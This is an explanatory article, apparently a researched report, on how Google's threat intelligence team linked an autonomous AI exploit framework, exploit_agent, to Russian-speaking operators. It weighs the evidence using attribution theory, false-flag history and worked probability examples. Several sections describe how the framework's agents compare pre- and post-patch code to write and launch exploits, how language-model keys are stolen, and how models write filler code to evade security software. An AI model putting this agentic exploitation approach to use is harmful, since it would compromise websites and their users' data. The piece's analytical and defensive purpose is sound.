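# How Google's November 2026 report linked autonomous AI attacks to Russian-speaking and China-linked hackers

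## Google's report and what it means to attribute a cyberattack

On 16 November 2026 Google published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, a report by Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), its team that tracks hackers. The report describes an AI system that found flaws in software, wrote code to exploit them and broke into organisations' computers without human intervention. GTIG's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish.

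The report links AI attack tools to two different sets of hackers. GTIG linked the AI system, which it calls exploit_agent, to Russian-speaking hackers because the operation's code contained comments in Russian. It did not name a group or a state, as Otto (2026) noted in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. GTIG also found evidence that a group with links to China was building a separate automated attack framework, probably for espionage. Neither Otto nor Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that the China-linked group took part in the exploit_agent attack.

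GTIG found exploit_agent on a staging server that outsiders could reach. Attackers use staging servers to keep their tools and stolen data during an operation. exploit_agent is an agentic attack framework, meaning software in which several AI agents plan and carry out the steps of an intrusion. In each agent, a language model picks the next step of a task, carries it out with software tools, reads the result and continues. When the maker of a popular web application publishes a patch, the agents compare the code before and after it, infer which flaw the patch repairs, then write and run an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw.

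"First" has a fairly narrow meaning here. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at GTIG, called the case the first example GTIG had identified of a threat actor using language models to find a flaw, write the exploit and use it to break in. (A "threat actor" is the person or group behind hostile activity on computer networks.) Someone else may have done it earlier without Google noticing. In May, GTIG had reported a partial version, in which criminals planned a mass attack using an exploit for a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. GTIG believed AI had helped to develop that exploit.

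Somebody installed exploit_agent and gave it the keys it needed to call commercial language models, even if it then ran with "no human in the loop". Attribution is the judgement of who carried out a cyberattack, and here it means identifying whoever set up the agent.

### Where Google's evidence comes from

Vanderlee wrote the November 2026 report with Aurora Blum, Jess Xia and David Mainor. It is part of a regular series. The February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* updated findings from November 2025, and further issues followed in May and September.

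GTIG works with Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, which companies call in after a break-in to establish what happened. Mandiant's investigators spent more than 500,000 hours on such work in 2025, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). This work gives Google evidence from inside victims' networks. GTIG also researches hackers and their servers, and Google can watch for misuse of its products. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 drew on Mandiant's cases, GTIG's own research and Gemini, Google's AI model. CyberInsider describes a similar mix of sources for the September issue.

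Google can learn in detail how hackers use Gemini. In May, GTIG described one hacking group telling Gemini to act as a senior security auditor, and another sending it thousands of repetitive prompts about known software flaws. Less of this detail is available for exploit_agent, and the evidence for it came from the server. Its operator had connected it to several models, some of them running locally, and prompts to a local model never pass through a company that could log them.

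Google also sells defences against the attacks it reports. On the same day as the report, it published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a post promoting a Gemini-based product called Google AI Threat Defense. This is a reason to be a little wary of the dramatic framing ("a significant threshold"), but not much of a reason to doubt the attribution, since Google has no obvious commercial motive to prefer a Russian-speaking culprit to any other.

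### Four claims about an attacker

People often talk as though analysts have either attributed an attack or failed to. Collier and Ronis (2023), in *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution*, an article for Mandiant, argue that the work is messier than that, and the exploit_agent case is a good illustration. Someone who hears that "the Russians did it" could take it to mean any of these:

1. The people behind the attack use Russian.
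2. They work from Russia.
3. They are a particular group that analysts already track.
4. A Russian government body directed them.

Each claim usually takes more evidence than the one above it. Words in a configuration file are evidence of the language somebody used, but they don't prove where that person lives, because people speak Russian in many countries. Even the language may be uncertain, since an attacker can plant foreign words to make the attack look like someone else's work (a "false flag"). To place an operator in a country, analysts would want evidence independent of the text, such as network records or payments.

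Tying an attack to a known group requires matching it to that group's earlier operations. The most direct evidence is indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses, domain names and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, but attackers can easily change all of these. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025) tested whether a group's habits identify it more reliably, as some analysts had hoped. It combined two datasets on hacking groups, then added the flaws each group had exploited and further techniques from threat reports. Even with this added detail, 64% of the groups had no behaviour unique to them, so for most groups a familiar way of working still leaves several suspects.

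State direction is harder still to establish, because orders and sponsorship seldom leave traces on a victim's computer. Analysts often infer it from the choice of victims. Mandiant's *Trello From the Other Side*, an account of phishing attacks on diplomats, notes that the targets fitted Russia's strategic priorities and the past record of APT29, a Russian espionage group. Mandiant had tracked APT29 since at least 2014, but still wrote only that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, was "likely" the sponsor.

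The order of the four claims is not strict. Collier and Ronis give the example of a team that is highly confident that the sponsor was the Russian state but less confident about which Russian group carried out the attack. So it matters which claim an analyst is making, as well as how confident the analyst is.

Collier and Ronis divide attribution into three tiers. Tactical attribution links related activity, such as a set of addresses and domains. Operational profiling describes the skill, motives and behavior of the people behind it. Strategic attribution supplies an identity, which may be a person's name or only the operation's sponsor. Google's public account of exploit_agent covers the first two tiers. GTIG linked the tools, scripts and stolen data on one server and described an operator who uses Russian, but it named neither a person nor a sponsor.

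That is quite normal, because strategic attribution takes more staff, more time and better data, and most defenders can do without it. A company has to install the same patch whoever is attacking. Analysts also don't publish everything they think. Collier and Ronis write that a firm has to weigh the sensitivity of its sources, the victim's reaction and the political climate before going public. Google's silence about a group or a state is therefore weak evidence that its analysts have no suspect, although nobody can cite Google as having named one.

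### Google's labels for countries and groups

"Russian-speaking" belongs with the claim about language. It leaves open the hackers' citizenship, their location and any ties to the Russian state.

"China-nexus" is a stronger claim than "Russian-speaking" because it asserts a link to a country, but it does not accuse the Chinese government of directing the work. In the May issue, GTIG called APT27, a group it has long tracked, a "PRC-nexus threat actor" (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China). It used "suspected PRC-nexus" for an unnamed actor that had used AI tools against a Japanese technology firm, and "Russia-nexus" for intrusions against Ukrainian organisations. Readers cannot tell from these labels whether the hackers were intelligence officers, hired contractors or people working on their own account, or who gave the order. Although GTIG was using "Russia-nexus" by May, it went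 no further than "Russian-speaking" in the November report, according to the accounts by Otto and Information Age.

A group's name can also indicate a country. Google's older scheme used APT and a number for state-sponsored groups, and FIN and a number for groups that hack for money. In July 2026, Google began replacing these with two-word names, set out in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026). The first word identifies the group and the second its category: RELIC for Russia, CASTLE for China, ION for Iran, NEPTUNE for North Korea, and COMET for cybercriminals. For example, APT29 became ICE RELIC, and APT27 became SHORE CASTLE.

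The name COMET does not indicate a country. Google picks the category it considers most important for defenders, so a Russian-speaking gang that steals for profit would presumably become a COMET, and a reader could not tell from the name what language its members speak. GTIG named no group in the exploit_agent case, so it has not publicly placed the operator under either RELIC or COMET.

### UNC numbers

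Google's analysts usually can't tell at first who is behind new activity. When they can see that several pieces of activity belong together but not who is responsible, they give the cluster a number with the prefix UNC, for "uncategorized". The number means that analysts think one actor is behind the cluster, but it doesn't by itself identify that actor or its location. DomainTools' *Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution* cites Vanderlee as the author of Mandiant's explainer on this system.

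The best-known example began in 2020, when hackers got into many organisations through tampered software from SolarWinds. Mandiant published details of the hackers soon afterwards under the name UNC2452. Many months later, its analysts concluded that UNC2452 was APT29 and merged the two. Using a numbered name had let Mandiant warn defenders straight away without rushing to identify the hackers. In a smaller case, Mandiant tracked the phishing attacks on diplomats as UNC2652 and UNC2542 before merging both into APT29 in April 2022.

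A cluster can also get its own name without being merged into an older group. Google reserves UNC numbers for clusters in the early stages of investigation. UNC2814, the group that had Gemini play a security auditor, became DARK CASTLE in July 2026, which publicly places it in Google's China category. Other firms work similarly. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracks activity first as clusters, then as temporary groups, and finally as named actors, and it scores each piece of evidence for reliability and credibility.

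Many clusters stay hard to classify. Mandiant counted 41% of those it observed in 2025 as financially motivated and 16% as espionage, leaving about 43% in neither category. Merging clusters too early can also cause confusion. Collier and Ronis give the example of "Winnti", a name that security firms applied so inconsistently that it came to mean less and less.

### What low, moderate and high confidence mean

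Google publishes its confidence terms in the documentation for Google Threat Intelligence, the service customers use to look up hacking groups. The terms describe how sure Google's analysts are that activity belongs to a group they already track. The table is based on Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution*.

| Google's label | Confidence | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant Confirmed | Full | Analysts attribute the activity to the group outright |
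| Mandiant Suspected | Moderate or high | Several overlapping data points from high-quality information |
| Possible Association | Low | A single overlap, a generic similarity in methods, or a limited view of the activity |

Moderate and high confidence share the label "Suspected", so a customer cannot tell from the label which one applies. Mandiant is sometimes more exact in its blog posts. It wrote, for instance, that it suspected "with high confidence" that UNC2970, a cluster that had targeted security researchers and media companies, was UNC577, a cluster of North Korean activity dating back to at least 2013. The default view of a group's profile greys out low-confidence links, according to Google Threat Intelligence's *Curated Threat Actors*, and the profile gives a source country only where one is available.

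A confidence level applies to only one judgement. In May GTIG had "high confidence" that criminals had used an AI model to develop their exploit, based on the style of the code. That rating did not indicate how sure GTIG was of the criminals' identity. With exploit_agent, too, GTIG could be certain that an AI system ran the attack unaided and still have only a hunch about who started it.

Russian comments alone would probably support only a weak link on Google's scale. If the exploit_agent server and a known hacking group had only the use of Russian in common, that single, very generic overlap would rate a Possible Association at best.

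## The exposed server and the Russian-language text found on it

Google linked the attacks to Russian speakers based on files from a single staging server that the hackers had left open to the internet. Bayard (2026), in *Google a découvert des agents IA pirates à l'assaut de plusieurs sites*, an article for the French technology site 01net, attributes the exposure to a mistake by the hackers. It let researchers from GTIG and Mandiant see the hackers' own tools and stolen data, a better view than investigators usually get from a victim's computer.

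Mistakes like this are fairly common. Attackers need to copy their tools onto the machines they break into, and an easy way to do that is to run a basic web server. If the server doesn't require a password, researchers can download the files too. Other hackers who use AI agents have made the same mistake, and some of their servers held much clearer evidence of the hackers' identities or goals.

### What the researchers found

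Otto and Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, give much the same inventory of the server:

- exploit_agent itself, including a configuration file with a comment in Russian
- data stolen from victims
- scripts for exploring a victim's internal network, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a web server from a distance
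- a script that deletes webshells left by rival attackers

The stolen data is the strongest evidence that this was a real operation. A security researcher or student could have built something like exploit_agent as an experiment and left it on a badly protected server, but would be unlikely to have other organisations' data on the same server, or a script for removing rival attackers.

It's less clear how much of the stolen data exploit_agent obtained. The operator also had ordinary scripts for guessing passwords, and may have used these or other tools in some of the break-ins. GTIG says the operator used language models all the way through to unauthorised access, as Vanderlee told Information Age, but the news accounts don't separate what the agents took from what the operator took by other means. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was a little more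 cautious than Google in describing the system. He told Information Age that it was set up to get from a published fix to "an attempted break-in" without a person steering each step.

The server is the main link between the Russian text and the French victims. That is a reasonable basis for attributing both to one operation, but it would be a weaker one if several people shared the server, and hackers do share servers.

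### The AI system and its keys

Besides its local models, exploit_agent used frontier models, the most capable ones available. Its agents "continuously compare pre- and post-patch code", according to Google's report, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*.

This design doesn't narrow down the suspects much, because either a state agency or a small gang with some programming skill could have built the system. An attack that uses a zero-day, a flaw still unknown to the software's maker, can suggest a skilled or well-funded attacker, because such flaws are hard to find and expensive to buy. But exploit_agent worked from flaws that the makers had already repaired. According to Bayard, GTIG's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that reverse-engineering a patch is much easier than looking for a zero-day.

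The choice of software to attack is also a poor clue to the attacker's identity. In *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA*, an article for the French site Cyberattaque.org, Lazzaroni (2026) writes that Google mentioned analyses of Spectra, an add-on for WordPress websites, but that these analyses do not in themselves prove there is an exploitable flaw. WordPress runs a huge number of unrelated sites, so almost any attacker who wanted many targets might study its add-ons.

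The commercial models look like a more promising lead. A program that calls one normally has to supply an API key, a secret code that identifies the account to charge. The company that issued the key could look up who opened the account, how they paid and where they connected from, which could help identify the operator's country.

But hackers often use other people's keys. Google's report also covers "LLMjacking", in which thieves take over accounts or keys and run language models at the owner's expense. Lazzaroni reports that some of these intrusions cost the victim more than $100,000 in a single day. If exploit_agent's operator had bought or stolen keys, tracing them would lead to another victim. News accounts of the report don't name the commercial models that exploit_agent used or mention Google or anyone else tracing a key.

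### The comments in Russian

Google's attribution relied on Russian comments in the code. Comments are notes that programmers write for people reading the code, and the computer ignores them when it runs the program. Information Age reports that these comments were in "an installation of exploit_agent on one server" and includes an image from GTIG of comments that Google had translated.

Reporters quote only one of them, from a configuration file, where a user enters a program's settings. According to Otto, the comment instructed whoever was setting up exploit_agent to enter the API keys for "auto-exploitation" in that file and not in a chat. Riley gives part of it in English as "right here, not in the chat."

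The word "auto-exploitation" ties the Russian text to the attack itself. Programmers routinely borrow code from strangers, so a Russian comment in borrowed networking code would be nearly worthless as evidence about the attacker. But this comment concerns the part of the system that breaks into other people's computers, and its author presumably knew what the keys were for.

It is also an instruction, which means that it had an intended reader as well as an author. The author expected somebody to read Russian. But there are several ways this could have come about:

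1. A developer wrote the file for colleagues or customers, and had some group chat in mind where people were careless with keys.
2. The operator controlled the agents through a chat program, and the comment was a warning against pasting keys into it. In a separate case investigated by the security firm CloudSEK, the operator gave a fleet of AI agents their tasks over Telegram, a messaging service.
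3. The operator asked an AI coding assistant to write the file, and the assistant added the warning in the language of the conversation. "The chat" would then be the conversation with the assistant.

The third possibility is speculative but plausible. A coding assistant might well write "Put your keys here, not in the chat" to a user who was about to paste in a secret. If so, nobody on the operation typed the Russian sentence, but the user was still probably a Russian speaker, since people normally talk to an assistant in a language they read easily.

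In the first case, the author and the attacker could be different people. A Russian-speaking developer might have sold or given exploit_agent to someone else, who then filled in the keys and attacked French websites. That person could have used a translation program if they didn't know Russian. Google seems to have considered this possibility. Information Age reports that the comments suggested a Russian-speaking threat actor may have "developed and/or operated" the framework, which allows for someone who only built the tool, only ran it, or did both.

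The phrase "an installation" matters for the same reason. The comments would mostly be evidence about the developer if they came with every copy of exploit_agent, but about the operator if somebody added them while setting up this one. Comparing copies from two servers could settle this, but Google has publicly described only one copy.

All of this assumes the text is genuine. A hacker could have planted it, although a routine instruction about where to put API keys seems an unlikely thing to forge.

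### Whether there was other Russian text

It would help to know whether Google also found a manual or other technical documentation in Russian. A linguist can learn very little from a sentence or two in a configuration file. Several pages of documentation might show whether the author wrote like a native speaker, relied on machine translation or used the slang of a particular criminal forum, and whether the author was writing for customers.

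None of the main accounts quotes any such document. Otto, Riley and Information Age all describe comments, and Otto and Riley mention the configuration file in particular. Bayard says the tool was configured in Russian. Geekweek's Polish article *AI atakuje i wykrada dane bez udziału ludzi* comes closest to describing something more. It refers to exploit_agent using "Russian-language software" but doesn't explain what the software was. The phrase could easily be a loose description of the same comments, or of documentation that other reporters left out.

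The only Russian-language evidence that reporters have described in any detail is some comments in one copy of one tool, and only one instruction from those comments has been quoted. Otto's account gives no other basis for the attribution, such as the server's location, the operator's working hours or a payment.

### The French victims

GTIG concluded from data on the server that the operator was particularly interested in French websites connected with media, entertainment and education. Riley attributes this conclusion to "victim telemetry", records that software automatically collects about the computers it deals with.

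Lazzaroni writes that Google did not name the French organisations or confirm that the operator had compromised all of them. An attacker's files can include sites that a tool only scanned, sites where an attack failed and sites that the attacker entered, and the phrase "interested in" covers all three.

A hacking group's target list, read without its logs, can give a greatly exaggerated idea of the damage. ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147's Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* describes a server that belonged to UAT-10147, a group that uses AI agents. Cisco's security research team, Talos, went through all 6,360 files on it. The logs covered scans of more than 650,000 systems, but in one of the attacks that worked, the group managed to run commands on only 24 of the 13,028 machines it tried, or fewer than one in 500.

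exploit_agent may well have had a better success rate, since it was a different system and attacked recently patched software. But Google's report gives reasons for caution about AI-written exploits in general. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, repaired two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most of them didn't work and were probably the product of AI, according to Otto.

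The most natural explanation for the French sites is that the operator chose France. The operator may instead have chosen software that happened to be popular with French publishers and schools, and the agents then found victims wherever it was installed. The server might also have held only one batch of work, and the operator could have had a German batch on another machine that Google never saw. Bayard writes that the hackers gave priority to French sites, which fairly describes this server but may not be true of everything the operator did.

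Neither explanation reveals much about the operator's nationality, because a person anywhere can attack a French school's website and doesn't need to know French if an AI model reads the text.

Lazzaroni writes that nothing shows AI agents carried out the attacks that affected 25 of France's 30 regional education authorities between July and September 2026, or the theft of identification data on 22 million people from the mail service Maileva. Education is one of the three sectors on Google's list, but that alone is far too little evidence to tie exploit_agent to any of these attacks.

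### Crime or espionage

Criminals and spies use many of the same techniques, so the best evidence of motive is usually what they steal. CloudSEK found two other exposed servers where the motive was clear. One held wallet keys and records of cryptocurrency mining revenue, and its operator, who mostly attacked cryptocurrency organisations, obviously wanted money. The other belonged to Silent Lynx, a group that spies on Central Asian governments, and its contents would probably be of no use to an ordinary thief. It held more than 2,000 documents addressed to or routed through Tajikistan's defence ministry, on subjects such as flight clearances and air-defence cooperation, according to IntelFusions' *Exposed spy server reveals theft of Tajik defence files* (2026). The records also showed months of access to the national railway, and the operator had prepared bait for a coming campaign against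 Turkmenistan.

Reporters describe the country and sectors of exploit_agent's victims but not the contents of the stolen data. This is the biggest gap in the evidence about motive, because the public descriptions are compatible with either crime or spying. Lists of customers' email addresses and passwords would suggest a criminal who meant to sell them, while a journalist's correspondence with sources would suggest a spy.

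The victims' sectors don't clearly indicate espionage or crime either. Spies have good reasons to break into news organisations, and universities hold research that governments want, but entertainment sites are a less obvious target for espionage. All three sectors run many websites with large numbers of registered users, whose data a criminal could sell.

The script that deletes rivals' webshells suggests competition for access. When a flaw becomes public, many attackers target the same vulnerable websites at once, so a latecomer may find someone else's webshell already installed. Deleting it gives the latecomer sole control. This is useful to a criminal who sells access to hacked sites, because buyers will pay less for a site that other gangs can also enter. A spy could also use the script, since a clumsy rival might attract the attention of the site's owner. The script is better evidence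 of the kind of website involved, since the operator evidently expected to find other intruders there.

The use of these tools slightly suggests crime rather than espionage. Google found that autonomous attack frameworks leave conspicuous traces, which Otto describes as trading stealth for speed. A criminal who needs only a few minutes on each of several hundred sites might accept that trade, but a spy who wants to read a ministry's mail for a year normally would not. This is only a tendency, though, as Silent Lynx used an AI agent for espionage and kept its access for months.

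The exploit_agent server looks somewhat more like the work of criminals than of spies. The operator seems to have attacked many fairly ordinary websites, in competition with other intruders, using a fast and noisy tool. None of the public evidence requires a government's involvement, but Google has not publicly concluded that the operator was a criminal rather than a spy. Matthews (2026), in the Newsweek article *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, calls the people who deploy such systems "criminals", but this could mean anyone who breaks into computers illegally.

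### What Google left out

Matthews notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked. The news accounts are consistent with anything from a handful of victims to several hundred.

Google named no group or state either, though it is usually willing to name Russian groups when it can. Two days after the exploit_agent report, Mandiant published a study of COLD RELIC, a group that US authorities have linked to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian cyber-espionage group used stolen cloud data to hack into organizations*, describes how the group downloaded an American organisation's entire cloud drive, read its email for months and used what it had stolen to help compromise a second organisation. Its earlier targets included government officials and defence contractors. Mandiant therefore had a known group, a typical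 set of victims and a long record of behaviour to work with, while Google seems to have had nothing comparable from the exploit_agent server.

The coverage gives no UNC number for exploit_agent's operator, although Google uses these numbers for Russian hackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Distinct Clusters Target Individuals of Interest to Russia* (August 2026) describes several "Russian clusters" that broke into people's accounts and identifies one as UNC6293.

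The news accounts also don't give a confidence level for the link to Russian speakers. Otto quotes a passage in which Google uses the phrase "highly likely", but it refers to Google's prediction that hackers would keep using such frameworks, not to its attribution. The wording for the Russian link is softer. Information Age describes the comments as "suggesting" that a Russian speaker "may have" been involved, and Geekweek calls the operator "suspected". These words would fit a low or moderate level of confidence, although Google's analysts could be more certain than a reporter's paraphrase makes them sound.

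The same accounts give no server address, domain name or file fingerprint. News stories usually omit these details even when a security firm has published them, so Google didn't necessarily withhold them. IntelFusions published the address of the Silent Lynx server, and CloudSEK published the address of the server in the cryptocurrency case. With an address, another firm can search its own records for earlier attacks from the same machine, find out who rented it, or look for other servers with the same configuration. Any of these could produce evidence about exploit_agent's operator that doesn't depend on a comment in Russian.

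## How much Russian-language text shows about who ran the attack

The Russian comments on the exploit_agent server are decent evidence that the attacker speaks Russian, weak evidence that the attacker works from Russia, and almost no evidence that the Russian government ordered the attack. Attributing the attack to Russia requires all three inferences.

### From the comments to a Russian speaker

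The comment about API keys was a practical instruction for someone who could read Russian. Programmers often write such notes for themselves and their colleagues, without thinking about investigators.

The comment's location also matters. Google found it in a settings file on the attacker's own server, and the operator probably didn't expect anyone at Google to read it. Analysts often find foreign words in malware, but an attacker puts malware on a victim's computer knowing that a security firm may take it apart.

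This reasoning assumes that the operator exposed the server by mistake, as attackers often do. For example, *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) describes three open directories that the security firm Hunt.io found on one server in July 2026, while an AI agent was still exploring the ministry's network. Someone who wanted to frame Russian speakers could have opened the exploit_agent server on purpose, but there are easier ways to plant a few words of Russian than to give away a working attack tool and a lot of stolen data and hope that a researcher finds them.

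### A worked example

Nobody has published the statistics needed to say how strong this evidence is. The numbers in this example are made up to show what its strength depends on.

Suppose Russian speakers ran 300 of 1,000 attacks broadly like this one, so that before looking at any text, there is a 30% chance that the operator speaks Russian (the "prior"). Suppose also that investigators with access to the attackers' files would find this sort of Russian text in 50% of the Russian speakers' attacks and 2% of the others. They would then find it in 150 of the 300 attacks by Russian speakers and 14 of the other 700. Russian speakers would therefore have run 150 of the 164 attacks with Russian text, or about 91%.

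Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(Russian speaker | text) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7) ≈ 0.91

Now suppose copied tools and false flags are more common, so that Russian text turns up in 10% of the operations run by people who don't speak Russian. That makes 70 cases instead of 14, and the probability that the operator speaks Russian falls to 150 out of 220, or about 68%.

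The result depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 25 to 1 in the first version and 5 to 1 in the second. Halving the 50% figure would lower that ratio as much as doubling the 2% figure. In practice the 2% figure is more open to dispute, because it's small and nobody knows it well, so an analyst could be wrong about it by a factor of five without noticing.

The prior matters too:

| Chance that the operator speaks Russian, before seeing the text | After, if 2% of other operations contain such text | After, if 10% do |
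|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 36% |
| 30% | 91% | 68% |
| 50% | 96% | 83% |

A prior of 30% that the operator speaks Russian doesn't seem unreasonable, since Russian speakers have long been prominent in ransomware and in the trade in stolen access. But with the same evidence, someone who started at 10% and worried that the tools might have been copied would conclude the operator probably doesn't speak Russian.

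Google found several comments, but multiplying by 25 again for each one would be a mistake. Ten Russian comments from one file are only slightly stronger evidence than one. If one person wrote them all, the second was bound to be in Russian once the first was. The same is true if the file was copied, because its comments were copied with it.

An attacker who doesn't speak Russian could still have Russian text in their files, mainly because they bought or copied the tool, planted the text, or had a language model write it.

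### A bought or copied tool

Attackers constantly reuse other people's code, often without removing traces of who wrote it. CloudSEK investigated a Russian-speaking hacker who sold access to companies' networks and found exploit code for at least a dozen flaws among the hacker's files. Most of it was copied unchanged from published demonstrations, and several copies still contained details about their original authors. An analyst who mistook those details for the hacker's own would have accused a security researcher who had never accessed the victims' networks.

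Attackers also reuse whole tools written by other groups. In 2022 a group calling itself NB65 adapted leaked code from Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, and used it against organisations in Russia. Anyone who attributed those attacks by the origin of the code would have wrongly blamed Conti.

Russian instructions wouldn't have deterred a buyer who couldn't read them, since exploit_agent's operator evidently had several language models that could translate them.

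The first reply is that sellers write a tool's instructions for their customers. A developer who hoped to sell exploit_agent around the world would presumably write them in English, so instructions in Russian suggest that the developer expected buyers who read Russian. If the attacker bought the tool, the attacker and the developer would be different people, but the attacker would be no less likely to be a Russian speaker. This reply doesn't work if the tool leaked or was stolen, because the developer wouldn't have chosen its users.

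Another reply is that attackers now have less need to buy such tools. Craig Costello, the Queensland computer scientist, told Information Age that AI lowers the cost of work for which smaller criminal groups might once have needed a specialist. If a moderately skilled person can build something like exploit_agent with a coding assistant, fewer people will try to buy one from a Russian developer. But AI also helps the developer produce more tools to sell.

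How much the Russian text shows about the attackers depends partly on whether other hackers have copies of exploit_agent. Hackers use many open-source attack frameworks, and a Russian comment in a tool that anybody can download would be weak evidence of who used it. The news coverage doesn't describe exploit_agent as a public tool or mention an advertisement for it, so it is more likely to be private. But outsiders probably couldn't distinguish a private tool from one that a developer had sold to three or four customers.

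If Google is wrong about who ran the attack, the most plausible explanation is that the operator used a tool that someone else made. People use others' tools every day, and doing so requires no deception or unusual motive.

### Planted text

Hackers have planted Russian text in malware before. In early 2017 attackers tried to infect computers at Polish banks through the website of Poland's financial regulator. Analysts at BAE Systems, a British defence and security company, found Russian words in Latin letters among the malware's commands, although other technical evidence connected the malware to Lazarus, a group that the US government links to North Korea.

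The commands were in bad Russian. One was "vykhodit", which means something like "to be going out", but a Russian programmer would more naturally use the noun "vykhod" for "exit". Another, "kliyent2podklyuchit", translates "client2connect" word for word and keeps the English pun on "2" and "to", which doesn't work in Russian. The spelling "kliyent" looks like the pronunciation guide in an online translator. Russians typing in Latin letters normally write "klient". BAE concluded that whoever wrote the commands wasn't a native speaker and had inserted the Russian words as a false flag.

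By comparison, a directory of hacking groups kept by the security company Strobes describes members of the bank-robbing gang Silence as Russian-speaking because of the language of their commands. Group-IB, the firm that exposed the gang, reported commands such as "htrjyytrn", which is what the keys for "реконнект" ("reconnect") produce when the keyboard is set to English. This mistake, or lazy habit, comes from using a Russian keyboard, and a forger with a dictionary would be unlikely to think of it.

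Details of the language can sometimes distinguish real Russian speakers from impostors. But reporters have quoted the exploit_agent comment only in English, and a translation hides the kind of error that exposed Lazarus. A fluent reader might notice something odd in the original. Flawless Russian, however, would be weaker evidence of a real Russian speaker than it would have been in 2017, because a forger can now ask a language model for a natural Russian sentence instead of copying words from an online translator.

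Attackers can also forge traces that don't involve human language. In February 2018, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Many Windows programs contain a hidden record, called the Rich header, that lists the versions of the Microsoft programming tools used to build them. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, found that the Rich header in the part of Olympic Destroyer that wiped data was identical to one in an earlier Lazarus program. This looked like an excellent match because two unrelated programs would rarely share the same header by chance.

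Kaspersky's researchers then found that the header didn't match the rest of the program. It listed tools from the late 1990s, but the code contained traces of much newer ones. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over this attack and several others. The Russian officers had posed as North Koreans within about a year of hackers tied to North Korea posing as Russians.

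The 2016 paper *Wave Your False Flags!*, by Brian Bartholomew and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who then worked at Kaspersky, had already collected cases like these. It showed how attackers had manipulated the clues that analysts rely on, including timestamps, words left in code, servers, tools and the choice of victims. Duqu 2.0, a spying tool, contained the string "ugly.gorilla", a reference to the nickname of a well-known Chinese military hacker. A group called Wild Neutron left a Romanian phrase for "goodbye" and a Russian word for "successfully" in its malware, so its members either spoke several languages or added the words for fun. After one victim noticed an intrusion by Turla, a Russian-speaking espionage group, Turla installed a rare piece of Chinese malware on the victim's network to keep the investigators busy.

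It's hard to say what these cases imply about exploit_agent, because they show that attackers plant language evidence but not how often. Analysts know only about the forgeries that failed. If someone planted Russian text convincingly in 2019, the attack is presumably still recorded as "Russian-speaking". The small number of known false flags is therefore only moderate evidence that false flags are rare.

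Still, this doesn't look like a false flag. Most known cases involve spies, who have good reasons to mislead investigators, since exposure could cause a diplomatic crisis. A thief who breaks into French entertainment sites has much less to gain from faking a nationality. Thieves want to avoid arrest, but most can do that by hiding their names and addresses. A forger would also want the evidence found, and would do better to leave it on the victims' computers, where investigators were certain to look. Lazarus and the GRU both put their fake clues in the malware itself.

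The public evidence doesn't rule out a forger who anticipated all of this and planted a boring comment on a private server because it would look authentic. But one could explain away any evidence this way, so the possibility shouldn't get much weight without positive signs of forgery, like the mismatch in the Rich header.

### Comments from a language model

Until a few years ago, an analyst who found a comment in a program could assume that a person had written it. That assumption is no longer safe, and Google's own work is a good demonstration of why. The criminals' exploit that Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 was a script in Python, a common programming language, that let an attacker with a stolen password get past the second login step on a popular administration tool. GTIG recognised a language model's work in it because the script was suspiciously well presented.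 It had:

- a large number of explanatory notes of the kind found in tutorials
- a severity score for the flaw, which the model had simply invented
- detailed help menus and tidy, textbook formatting

Criminals don't usually include tutorials in their exploits, and a person who knew the flaw was secret would have had no official score to quote.

GTIG also analysed CANFAIL, malware that hackers with links to Russia had used against Ukrainian organisations. CANFAIL contained blocks of useless code, probably there to hide the harmful parts from security software. Comments beside these blocks explained that the program didn't use them. A human trying to disguise the program would hardly add such comments. GTIG concluded that the hackers had probably asked a model to write filler code, and that the model had added the comments.

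A model could have written the exploit_agent comments in the same way. What would follow from this depends on why the comments came out in Russian:

1. The operator talked to the model in Russian, and it replied in kind.
2. The operator had a foreign tool and asked a model to translate its comments into Russian. This would actually be better evidence about the operator than a Russian original, because people translate things into languages they can read.
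3. The operator asked for Russian comments in order to mislead investigators. This is a false flag, and AI has made it very cheap. Lazarus's programmers had to assemble their Russian word by word, but today's forger needs a single sentence of instructions.
4. Somebody else had the model write the comments, and the operator got hold of the tool later.

In the first two cases, analysts can still infer that the operator speaks Russian. The other two are AI-assisted versions of planted text and copied tools. So the possibility that a model wrote the text isn't really a separate reason to doubt that inference. It does more to weaken the evidence analysts might have used to learn more about the operator, such as spelling mistakes, slang and personal habits, because a model removes or replaces all of these.

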